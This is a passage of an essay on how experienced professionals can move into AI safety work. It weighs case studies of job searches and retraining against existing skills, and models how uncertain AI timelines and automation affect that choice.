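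Older people also have less time to replace the savings they spend. Someone who can save $10,000 a year needs six years to replace $60,000. That is a setback at 35, but at 55 it is half the time left before retirement at 67, and the money may have been part of a pension. An experienced professional in that position has good reason to keep working while studying and applying, and to resign only after receiving an offer or grant.

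## First-person accounts of moving in with existing experience

People who moved into AI safety with the skills they already had mostly describe long job searches rather than long periods of study. Three of them appear in 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety*, a set of interviews from 2026.

Renn had worked in communications at the Red Cross and the United Nations for more than ten years, covering humanitarian work that included the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. In early 2025 she stayed with friends who worked in Silicon Valley and decided that AI safety might soon matter more than anything else. She searched for five or six months, applying only to organisations whose mission she believed in. An adviser at 80,000 Hours introduced her to people at several of them, and then to the chief of staff at SaferAI, who encouraged her to apply for a post she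 had missed on the job boards. She got the job a few weeks later and now leads SaferAI's communications.

Renn learned about the field from those conversations and from contract work for an AI research lab, which she thinks helped her application. She doesn't mention taking a course. Her new job is close to her old one, since both involve explaining a fast-moving danger to officials and the public.

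### Testing fit before retraining

Cameron, the second person interviewed, originally hoped to do technical research. They had a master's degree in aerospace engineering and ten years' experience as a product manager in finance, at first writing database queries and later managing other product managers. They decided to change career in August 2023 and took BlueDot Impact's technical course on AI alignment in early 2024. Cameron enjoyed the course project and continued it afterwards, but learned from it that they were "technically very rusty" and perhaps the wrong person for research. They began applying for other kinds of work and became a research manager at MATS in January 2025.

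Cameron describes that job in *About my Job*. A mentor supervises each trainee's research, and the research manager helps with almost everything else. Cameron met each trainee for about half an hour a week to review progress and set goals, and spent about another hour on tasks such as commenting on drafts. They also tried to challenge trainees' plans, because someone who gets plenty of support but little criticism can waste months on uninformative experiments.

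Research managers at MATS sometimes describe their strengths by dividing 15 points among the main parts of the job. Cameron gave six to managing people, four to supervising research, three to managing projects and two to coaching. Eleven of the 15 points therefore went to skills that a manager in finance could already have. Cameron thinks a research manager doesn't need deep technical knowledge, but must know the field well enough to see where a project fits. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months* is by someone who doesn't enjoy doing research but likes coaching researchers, so disliking research needn't rule the job out either.

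While still employed, Cameron learned that research was probably a poor fit. Someone who resigned to study machine learning could have lost a year's salary finding this out.

Suppose 100 people are considering two years of retraining, and 30 of them are suited to research. Each first does a 100-hour project, which gives the right answer about their suitability four times out of five.

| | Carry on to retrain | Stop after the project |
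|---|---|---|
| Suited to research (30) | 24 | 6 |
| Not suited (70) | 14 | 56 |

Of those who carry on, 63% are suited to research, compared with 30% at the start. The 56 who rightly stop avoid a combined 112 years of study, while all 100 projects together take less than six working years. But six people who would have done well give up. If one of them would have been an exceptional researcher, that loss could outweigh the time saved, so it makes sense for people who narrowly fail to repeat the test.

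Cameron's own test may have been too harsh, because Cameron was rusty and practice might have fixed that. Cameron's second daughter was also born around the time of the career change, and Cameron wishes they had pushed harder on the project and found a collaborator sooner. *Your goal isn't really to get a job*, written by an 80,000 Hours adviser mainly for students, recommends trying several projects of five to ten hours and investing in the skills that improve fastest. For someone who has not programmed in years, the rate of improvement is probably a fairer measure than the quality of the first attempt.

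Job applications can test fit too. Cameron applied for about 20 jobs and became keener on some they had been unsure about because they enjoyed the work tests. Early rejections are much less informative. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, a 2025 discussion with people who hire for charities and funders, one recruiter wrote that more than 100 applicants look plausibly qualified for most jobs. Even a suitable person might have only a 1% chance of getting each job, which would give them an 82% chance of being rejected 20 times in a row. Another recruiter, whose own mid-career job change took five months and more than 20 applications, learned most from rejections at later stages.

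Cameron took 17 months to find a job, partly because they would not leave London or accept temporary work. These limits ruled out fellowships and grants but protected their young family. Cameron now thinks bolder steps would have had smaller downsides than they feared.

### A finance job after two more degrees

The third interview is with Nathan, who had five years of experience, about half as much as the other two interviewees. He had managed $20 billion of investment funds, which involved programming and large-scale data analysis. In early 2023 he became convinced that companies could make AI safer while earning a profit, and planned to start or join such a company. During his job search in 2024 he was studying for an MBA and a master's in computer science at the University of Chicago. He filled in a general form on the website of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and got a job there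 without a wider search. He is now its head of finance.

His case mixes the two routes. The job uses his knowledge of finance, but he finds general business skills and patience with unglamorous detail the most useful things he brought to it. He had at least some of those before the MBA. He doesn't say what the computer science degree contributed. It may have helped him understand his colleagues' work, or Goodfire might have hired him without it. The degrees also gave him a fallback, since he was applying to trading firms at the same time.

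### Longer searches

An urban planning consultant with 30 years of experience became operations director at MATS in June 2025. He had decided to change career in 2023, when he was 57, and had last applied for a job in 1994. At first he assumed that little of his experience would count in such a different field, and he only began to consider operations jobs in about April 2024. He received 50 rejections. In the first four months of 2025 alone, he applied for 27 jobs and spent 27 hours on seven work tests.

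He says he already had the skills he offered MATS before he started. He had gained an understanding of the field and people in it who could vouch for him. He joined a programme for founding AI safety organisations, then volunteered for six months as part-time chief operating officer of a research group he met there. The Centre for Effective Altruism turned him down for a job but later paid him to draw up its first operations budget. Three of the references he gave MATS came from work like this, and only one came from his planning career. He could have retired, so he had no deadline, whereas someone living on savings might have had to stop long before the 50th rejection.

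Another job seeker had run a private school in Abu Dhabi for ten years and then worked in evaluation and consulting. In *To the Bat Mobile* (November 2024), the former principal describes spending about 40% of a career break on applications and work tests, and 20% each on study, meeting people and free consulting. By then the principal had held more than 100 conversations and advised six organisations, but had no job. Much of the free work, such as weekly mentoring for the director of an AI safety organisation, drew on experience of running a school.

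In June 2025, the principal received a first offer, for a research manager post at an AI governance think tank, but the job would have left too little time for life outside work. A month later, after a referral from a careers adviser at Successif, the principal became an adviser there, guiding other people through the same career change.

Cameron, the planner and the principal all found work with organisations that train or advise newcomers. These organisations may be better than most at recognising experience from other fields, and they need many people who can coach and organise. The jobs also depend on funders continuing to pay to bring people into the field.

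### Small contracts and a quick move

Emily Marais, the freelance web designer who had no paid contract after six months, spent much of that time doing unpaid work. Marais redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and rebranded and rebuilt another's whole website, while treating paying clients "like a side project". Marais posted that account on 9 June 2026 and, in *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers* (Marais, 2026), reports receiving a first offer of paid work immediately afterwards.

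Marais doubts that looking for a full-time job would have led to an offer by then, since an organisation risks much less by paying a freelancer for two days. In reply, the grantmaker Josh Davidoff agreed that freelancing suits work with a clear end and standard, such as a website or a research memo. But someone on the staff has to write the brief and supply the background, and a freelancer who notices a deeper problem in the organisation will find it hard to raise. A communications consultant with more than 20 years of experience added that such contracts are rare. The planner's budget work shows that some senior work can be done freelance, though a chief operating officer's job is hard to split into two-day pieces.

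The software engineer in France who found policy work in three months made the quickest move, but this case is a poor guide for experienced professionals. According to *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, the engineer was just finishing a degree and had already spent two years in the French AI safety community. The work was mostly event logistics at a low salary, and the engineer could afford to take it because of savings and unemployment benefits. There was little competition because the organiser urgently needed a French speaker who knew about AI safety. The engineer found the job extremely hard with so little supervision, and would now insist on a fixed amount of weekly mentoring before accepting.

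### Writing in public and working for free

The advice to publish one's work comes partly from the leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed. Barnes (2025) explains in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that employers look for signs that an applicant is proactive, energetic and reasonable as well as able to do the work. Several hiring managers also told 80,000 Hours that they find it easier to advance candidates who have written about AI safety online.

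Others who replied to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* supported Ben West's objection that applicants should show success at the job they want. One argued that if applicants must know how to impress an unfamiliar community, employers will select good communications specialists and lose engineers and project managers who would rarely need that skill at work. Karen Maria Alston, who was attempting a similar move, thought public writing was a strong signal for research, policy and communications, but that the work itself was the best evidence for many operational jobs.

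An essay on AI risk is reasonable evidence that someone understands the field, but poor evidence that they can manage. 80,000 Hours recommends writing largely because a CV can't show how well someone understands AI safety. One thoughtful article could therefore help an operations director with a strong record whom employers reject for seeming new to the field. 80,000 Hours suggests a private writing sample as an alternative to publishing, although that is less useful for meeting people. Someone who understands AI safety but can't show that they run things well would do better to organise an event, as the 80,000 Hours adviser suggests. For a few jobs, writing can provide both kinds of evidence. West thinks that writing about recruitment may be one of the better ways for recruiters to show their skill.

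A commenter on *Your goal isn't really to get a job* pointed out that employers may hire nobody if they can't tell whether any candidate is excellent. A candidate with visible work that employers can check might therefore fill a post that would otherwise stay empty, rather than just move ahead of other applicants.

Unpaid work is closer than an essay to the evidence West wants, but it takes far more time. Ten hours a week for six months is 260 hours, or about $21,000 in lost income for someone who could charge $80 an hour. Marais had heard hints of exploitation and saw how it could happen when worried people need unpaid work to get paid work and others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. But Marais also wondered whether some tolerance for uncertainty was a fair requirement in a field that relies on a small pool of donors.

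Another commenter argued that if organisations were desperate for generalists, presumably nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job, so at most the field is short of highly skilled generalists. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why employers should get the work free. They already pay for smaller samples of work, such as the planner's seven work tests in 2025, which earned him $1,510, or about $56 an hour. An organisation that intends to use a finished website can pay for it too.

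Volunteering still helped the planner and the engineer, because people whose opinion employers trusted saw their work. Before agreeing to an unpaid project, an applicant could reasonably ask for an end date and for someone senior to review the result and act as a reference. Without such a reviewer, the project may do little more for the applicant than add an item to their CV.

### What the successes leave out

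The times in these accounts start from different points, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Previous work | New work | Time taken | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian communications, over 10 years | Communications lead | 5 to 6 months | Start of the job search |
| Product management in finance, 10 years | Research manager | 17 months | Decision to move |
| Portfolio management, 5 years | Head of finance | A year or more, partly as a student | Forming a plan in early 2023 |
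| Urban planning and nonprofit work, 30 years | Operations director | 18 to 20 months | First serious efforts in late 2023 |
| School leadership and consulting, 14 years | Careers adviser | About 15 months | First relevant event |
| Freelance web design | First offer of freelance work | About 6 months | First steps in late 2025 |
| Software engineering studies | Policy event organiser | 3 months | Leaving a software job |

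Cameron's move took about three years and the engineer's at least two, counting from when they began reading seriously about AI safety. The shorter times in the table are partly due to preparation people did before they started counting.

Even with consistent dates, the table could not show the odds of finding work, because everyone in it found at least some paid work. One person who replied to Marais's first account observed that people inside organisations see "a 100% success rate", since all their colleagues got in. 80,000 Hours chose three successful people to interview and ended by inviting readers to apply for its advice. Its *What should you do next?* also reuses Renn's praise of her adviser as a testimonial. Her account may be entirely accurate, but services don't choose testimonials from clients who are still looking for work.

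People who fail often take the same steps as those who succeed. An operations applicant who replied to Marais had been unemployed for 15 months, and a communications specialist with over 20 years of experience replied that they had not found the shortage people described. Like many in the interview study of applicants, both had taken courses and met people in the field. The success stories therefore can't show that courses or conversations made the difference. The former principal acknowledged that hindsight had probably made the path look more logical than it felt, and that others may have tried the same things without success.

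Some of the planner's rejection emails give a sense of how many people are missing from such stories. Three operations jobs that turned him down had 372, 130 and 170 applicants. If each employer hired one person, three of the 672 applications succeeded, or one in 224. At that rate, and assuming independent decisions, someone who sent 51 applications would have about a 20% chance of at least one offer. The planner got an offer, which could mean that he was a much stronger candidate than most or that he was lucky.

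The accounts show that employers have hired experienced people for their management, communications and coaching skills without first requiring them to become machine learning researchers.

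## Short AI timelines and the automation of machine learning work

In 2022, a master's student in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam was choosing between a four-to-five-year PhD and an engineering career that needed much less preparation. The student had come to think there was an even chance of human-level AI within 15 years, and asked how much this should affect the choice. In AI safety, "timelines" are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed human experts at most work.

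If the student had started a PhD straight after the master's, it would end in 2027 or 2028. Some well-known forecasters now give roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, training that looked like a modest delay in 2022 would take up most or all of the time left before then.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They mean an AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

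Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, they calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. Their projections of various trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028.

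Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Croxton reports that some experts say superintelligent AI, which would outdo people at nearly everything, may arrive as soon as 2027 (*‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026).

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor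 set out the basis of this view in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

They give no date for human-level AI and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. If they are right, though, human work on laws and institutions could stay useful long after that happens.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions whether automating AI research would lead to AI that can do everything else. An AI system could outperform every machine learning researcher and still lack the data to master other work, and METR's report has no evidence on this. Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments could explain about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes a position in between and puts the chance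 of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress, which is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

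But the same forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. According to FutureSearch, a company that helped write the original *AI 2027* forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that codes better than people slipped to late 2029 during 2025. By April 2026, his median for the full automation of coding had moved earlier, to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed, less than three months before the sharp revision.

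Someone who starts a two-year course because of one of these forecasts will probably see the forecast change several times before finishing. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

### A deadline that nobody knows

The model with a fixed deadline assumed that people know how many useful years they have left. A better model for AI treats the date as uncertain. The simplest version gives the deadline the same chance of arriving every year, so the probability that it has not arrived after t years is

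S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

where m is the median, the time by which the deadline is as likely as not to have arrived. If m is two years, the deadline has a 50% chance of holding off for two years, 25% for four and 12.5% for six.

A person who takes r years to prepare gets to do useful work only if the deadline holds off that long, which has probability S(r). Because the yearly chance never changes, anyone who gets that far can then expect the same further time on average, which is about 1.44 × m. This average is the same on both routes, so it cancels out when one divides the expected working time on one route by that on the other. If retraining takes d years longer than preparing to use existing expertise, and the odds of being hired are equal, retraining is the better choice only if

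V_r / V_e > 2^(d/m)

where V_r and V_e are again the value of a year's work on each route. With the earlier example of two years' retraining against six months' preparation, d is 1.5. The table compares the results with those for a fixed deadline. The last column adds retirement in ten years, which also cuts working time short.

| Years to the deadline (exact or median) | Fixed deadline | Uncertain deadline | Uncertain deadline, retirement in 10 years |
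|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.12 times | 1.07 times | 1.23 times |
| 5 | 1.5 times | 1.23 times | 1.34 times |
| 3 | 2.5 times | 1.41 times | 1.49 times |
| 2 | retraining cannot win | 1.68 times | 1.73 times |

Approaching retirement affects the case for retraining most when AI timelines are long. With a median timeline of 15 years, retraining must raise the value of someone's work by 23% to be worthwhile if they retire in ten years, compared with 7% if retirement isn't a constraint. With a median of two years, retiring in ten makes almost no difference.

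For the student in Amsterdam, a PhD that took four years longer than preparing for an engineering job had to lead to work about 1.2 times as valuable as the engineering work to be worthwhile. If the median timeline were two years, it would have to be four times as valuable.

Delaying work to retrain is less of a disadvantage when the deadline is uncertain than when it is fixed and early, because an uncertain deadline may come late. Someone who retrains for two years achieves nothing if the deadline is certain to arrive in two years. If two years is only the median, they have an even chance of finishing in time and, if they do, can expect almost three years of work. The chance of a deadline within six months hardly affects the comparison, since that would leave no time for useful work whether the person retrained or used their existing expertise.

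Part of the difference arises because an uncertain deadline with a median of two years is almost three years away on average. But uncertainty favors retraining even when the averages are equal. With an average of three years, the threshold is 1.65 if the date is uncertain and 2.5 if it is fixed.

The rule is reliable only if the yearly chance of reaching the deadline is constant. Someone who is sure the deadline is one to three years away, with every date equally likely, needs retrained work to be six times as valuable. The November forecasts also give a wide range of thresholds. If the deadline is AI that can do all white-collar work, a 35% chance of it before 2028 gives a threshold of about 1.8, and a 65% chance gives about 4, assuming the same yearly chance continues afterwards.

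As in the fixed-deadline model, all these thresholds double if a person is twice as likely to find a job with existing expertise.

### Reasons to train despite a short timeline

Perhaps the last months before the deadline matter far more than earlier time, because people will then know which AI systems they have to make safe. If so, and if the deadline is fixed, the case for retraining is much stronger. If three years remain and the last is worth five times as much as each of the others, the threshold falls from 2.5 to 1.3, because the person who retrains and the person who doesn't are both working in that final year.

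With a constant yearly chance, however, the threshold does not change. Anyone who starts work in time has the same chance of being there for the decisive months, so the extra value raises both sides of the comparison equally. Someone who retrains is still more likely to miss those months altogether. People may get some warning, but someone who has already worked in the field for 18 months would be better able to respond. Some of the work also has to be done earlier, because a laboratory in a hurry can only use safety methods that already exist.

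If the value of work instead falls over time, for example because the field's current shortage of people eases, retraining looks worse. A decline of 10% a year would raise every threshold in the uncertain-deadline column by about 17%.

A better argument for retraining is that some trainees can do useful work before they finish. If a trainee is half as useful as a finished researcher from the sixth month onwards, the threshold at a median of two years falls from 1.68 to 1.25. This could describe a doctoral student whose supervisor already works on AI safety, but not a lawyer who spends the first year on programming and linear algebra.

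Work may also keep some of its value after the deadline. If someone has ten years to retirement and their work is worth a quarter as much after the deadline as before, the threshold at a median of two years is 1.37 instead of 1.73. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, mentioned an economic model by the research group Epoch AI in a May 2026 interview with his colleague Qureshi. In this model, human wages rise tenfold even after AI can do everything people can, and crash only years later, once the economy has fully adopted AI.

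Wages are a poor measure of how much someone can still do to reduce AI risk, though. If people lose control of AI at the deadline, safety work done afterwards will come too late to help. If they keep control, they may still need human auditors, negotiators and officials, but would have little use for human machine learning researchers once AI does that research better. The argument therefore supports using existing expertise at least as much as retraining.

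#### Different people, different dates

In the same interview, Todd sketched three timelines for AI that outperforms humans at most tasks. In the shortest, such AI arrives by 2029, and the longest includes a decades-long plateau. Todd argued that not everyone has to plan around the shortest, because a person's influence varies greatly over a career. A new graduate and a senior government official should therefore time their work differently.

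In an invented example, the deadline is equally likely to be 2, 10 or 30 years away. For a graduate with 40 working years ahead and little influence at first, two years of retraining is worthwhile if it makes later work at least about 1.13 times as valuable. For an official who retires in 15 years, this threshold is about 1.21 if every year of work counts equally. But if AI comes soon, the official may be one of the few people already able to change the government's response. If that makes each year of the official's work ten times as valuable in the two-year scenario, the threshold rises to 1.86.

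Few experienced professionals have that kind of influence. A mid-level accountant can do little more than the graduate to change what a government does in the next two years, so Todd's point gives the accountant less reason to hurry. It applies most to people already senior enough to make decisions that affect AI, or to advise those who do.

### AI tools and the retraining route

Automation changes the value of retraining well before any deadline. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that AI systems at Anthropic completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

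AI tools can shorten retraining. When Daniel Ziegler was preparing for OpenAI, he spent two to ten days programming and debugging each algorithm, and an AI agent can now do much of that work. Nobody seems to have measured how much faster people become useful researchers with this help. If it cut retraining from two years to one, the threshold at a median of two years would fall from 1.68 to 1.19, removing most of the penalty for delay.

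AI saves learners time on programming largely by doing it for them, which also means employers need fewer people to program. Employers and advisers have long recommended reproducing a published paper as practice and as proof of skill. AI has advanced fastest on this kind of task because there is a known result to check against. Reproducing a paper with an AI agent's help is weaker evidence of an applicant's skill than reproducing one by hand was in 2018.

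The same tools let people run experiments without retraining. A doctor who wants to know whether an AI model gives patients dangerous advice could describe the test in ordinary language and have an agent program it. The doctor's medical knowledge is then the scarce part. But the agent may measure the wrong thing, and a person with no training in experiments could easily miss the mistake. The doctor would probably benefit more from a few weeks learning to design and check tests of AI models than from a year learning to build the models.

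The work that remains for people is mostly supervision, which means choosing questions, judging whether a result is real and deciding what to try next. The rejected papers in Kapoor and colleagues' tests are some evidence that AI still does this poorly when it works alone. Experienced scientists may already have much of this judgement, but beginners usually acquire it over years of routine experiments. Employers expect to need fewer people for such experiments within two years. If AI takes over this junior work first, people who retrain lose both the job they were aiming for and their main way of preparing for a better one.

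It is uncertain how much AI has sped up machine learning research. In informal polls at Anthropic, researchers estimated that AI was speeding up their own work by as much as 12 times in October 2026. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, because even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its latest AI rather than the older GPT-5.2, and the typical answer was 40% of their team's staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

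These figures would mean very different job markets. At 1.3 times, a fixed amount of research would still need 77% of the previous working hours, but at seven times it would need only 14%. The 1.3 figure probably understates the total effect, because the researchers were valuing only the improvement since GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant.

If AI speeds up research, organisations may do more of it rather than employ fewer people. According to Todd, METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff to take on one or two each quarter. At that rate, the existing projects would take about four to eight years to get through. As long as AI can do only part of the work, each additional researcher at METR could finish more projects than before. This is the best reason to think that retraining could still be worthwhile in the next few years, at least for people who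 can learn fast enough to supervise AI rather than compete with it.

### Whether other occupations last longer

If AI makes machine learning research obsolete sooner than other work, each route has its own deadline. The uncertain-deadline rule then becomes

V_r / V_e > (m_e / m_r) × 2^(r_r/m_r − r_e/m_e)

where m_r is the median for the retrained work, m_e is the median for the existing occupation, and r_r and r_e are the ramp-up times. With two years of retraining and six months of other preparation:

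| Median for machine learning work | Median for existing occupation | Break-even value of retrained work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | 1.23 times |
| 3 years | 5 years | 2.5 times |
| 5 years | 3 years | 0.7 times |

A two-year difference in how long each kind of work lasts matters much more here than the 18-month delay. Retraining could be the better choice for someone whose current occupation will become obsolete first, even if each year of the new work is less valuable.

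The forecasters disagree about how long after machine learning research other white-collar work would be automated. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and think AI that can do all white-collar work could follow by the end of that year. In that case, law, operations and communications would be automated only months after machine learning research, and their main advantage would be that an experienced person can start now. If Tadepalli's doubts are justified, the gap could be much longer.

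Todd's general advice is to look for work that AI cannot fully automate, that makes AI more useful, or that people value because a human does it. Management, social skills and judgement in messy situations meet at least one of these criteria. Radiologists are his main example of how partial automation can help a profession. AI reads medical images well, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time on images. Their employment has risen, and their pay remains very high.

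Cash machines halved the staff a bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open, and the number of bank tellers rose for 20 years. It fell only when people began to bank on their phones. AI could cause the same rise and fall in other occupations much faster, so a rise in demand for lawyers or managers over the next two years would not prove that their work is safe.

Todd also distinguishes work that society could use far more of from work with fixed demand, such as filing an annual tax return. An organisation that can test AI models ten times faster may well want ten times as many tests, but faster payroll software doesn't give it more payroll to run. So a finance manager whose job is mostly routine accounts is in a weaker position than one who negotiates with funders, decides what the organisation can afford and takes responsibility for mistakes.

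Legal work divides similarly. AI can draft a contract or summarise a bill, but a legislator may still want to question a person who helped write it. Rules can also keep people employed. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of resistance that holds back useful technology. Such a ban would protect a lawyer's income without making the work more valuable to others, so someone who wants to reduce AI risk should give that protection little weight.

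In communications, AI has made text easy to produce. This threatens press officers who mostly write announcements more than those whom journalists trust and call for comment. That trust takes years to build, so a newcomer cannot quickly match it, even with good AI tools.

These are reasoned guesses about tasks, because there are few 2026 data on which AI safety jobs keep their value. Experienced professionals can roughly check their own position by listing the work they did in the past month and trying to get an AI agent to do it. If the agent can do most of it to a standard an employer would accept, their existing expertise may not keep its value much longer than a new skill in machine learning would. The check needs repeating because agents are improving quickly.

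Todd would not advise a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, even if AI lowers consultants' pay and raises plumbers', because plumbers might still earn less for a long time. Similarly, an operations director who would be only half as useful in a junior research role should not retrain merely because AI might automate operations somewhat sooner than research.

Short timelines also change which work is most urgent. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow down, followed by an international agreement. Todd thinks a pause would need broad political support, because companies are unlikely to stop voluntarily. Negotiators, officials, lawyers and campaigners could help bring about a pause and an agreement with skills they already have. If they succeeded, people who had begun retraining would have more time to finish and use what they learned.
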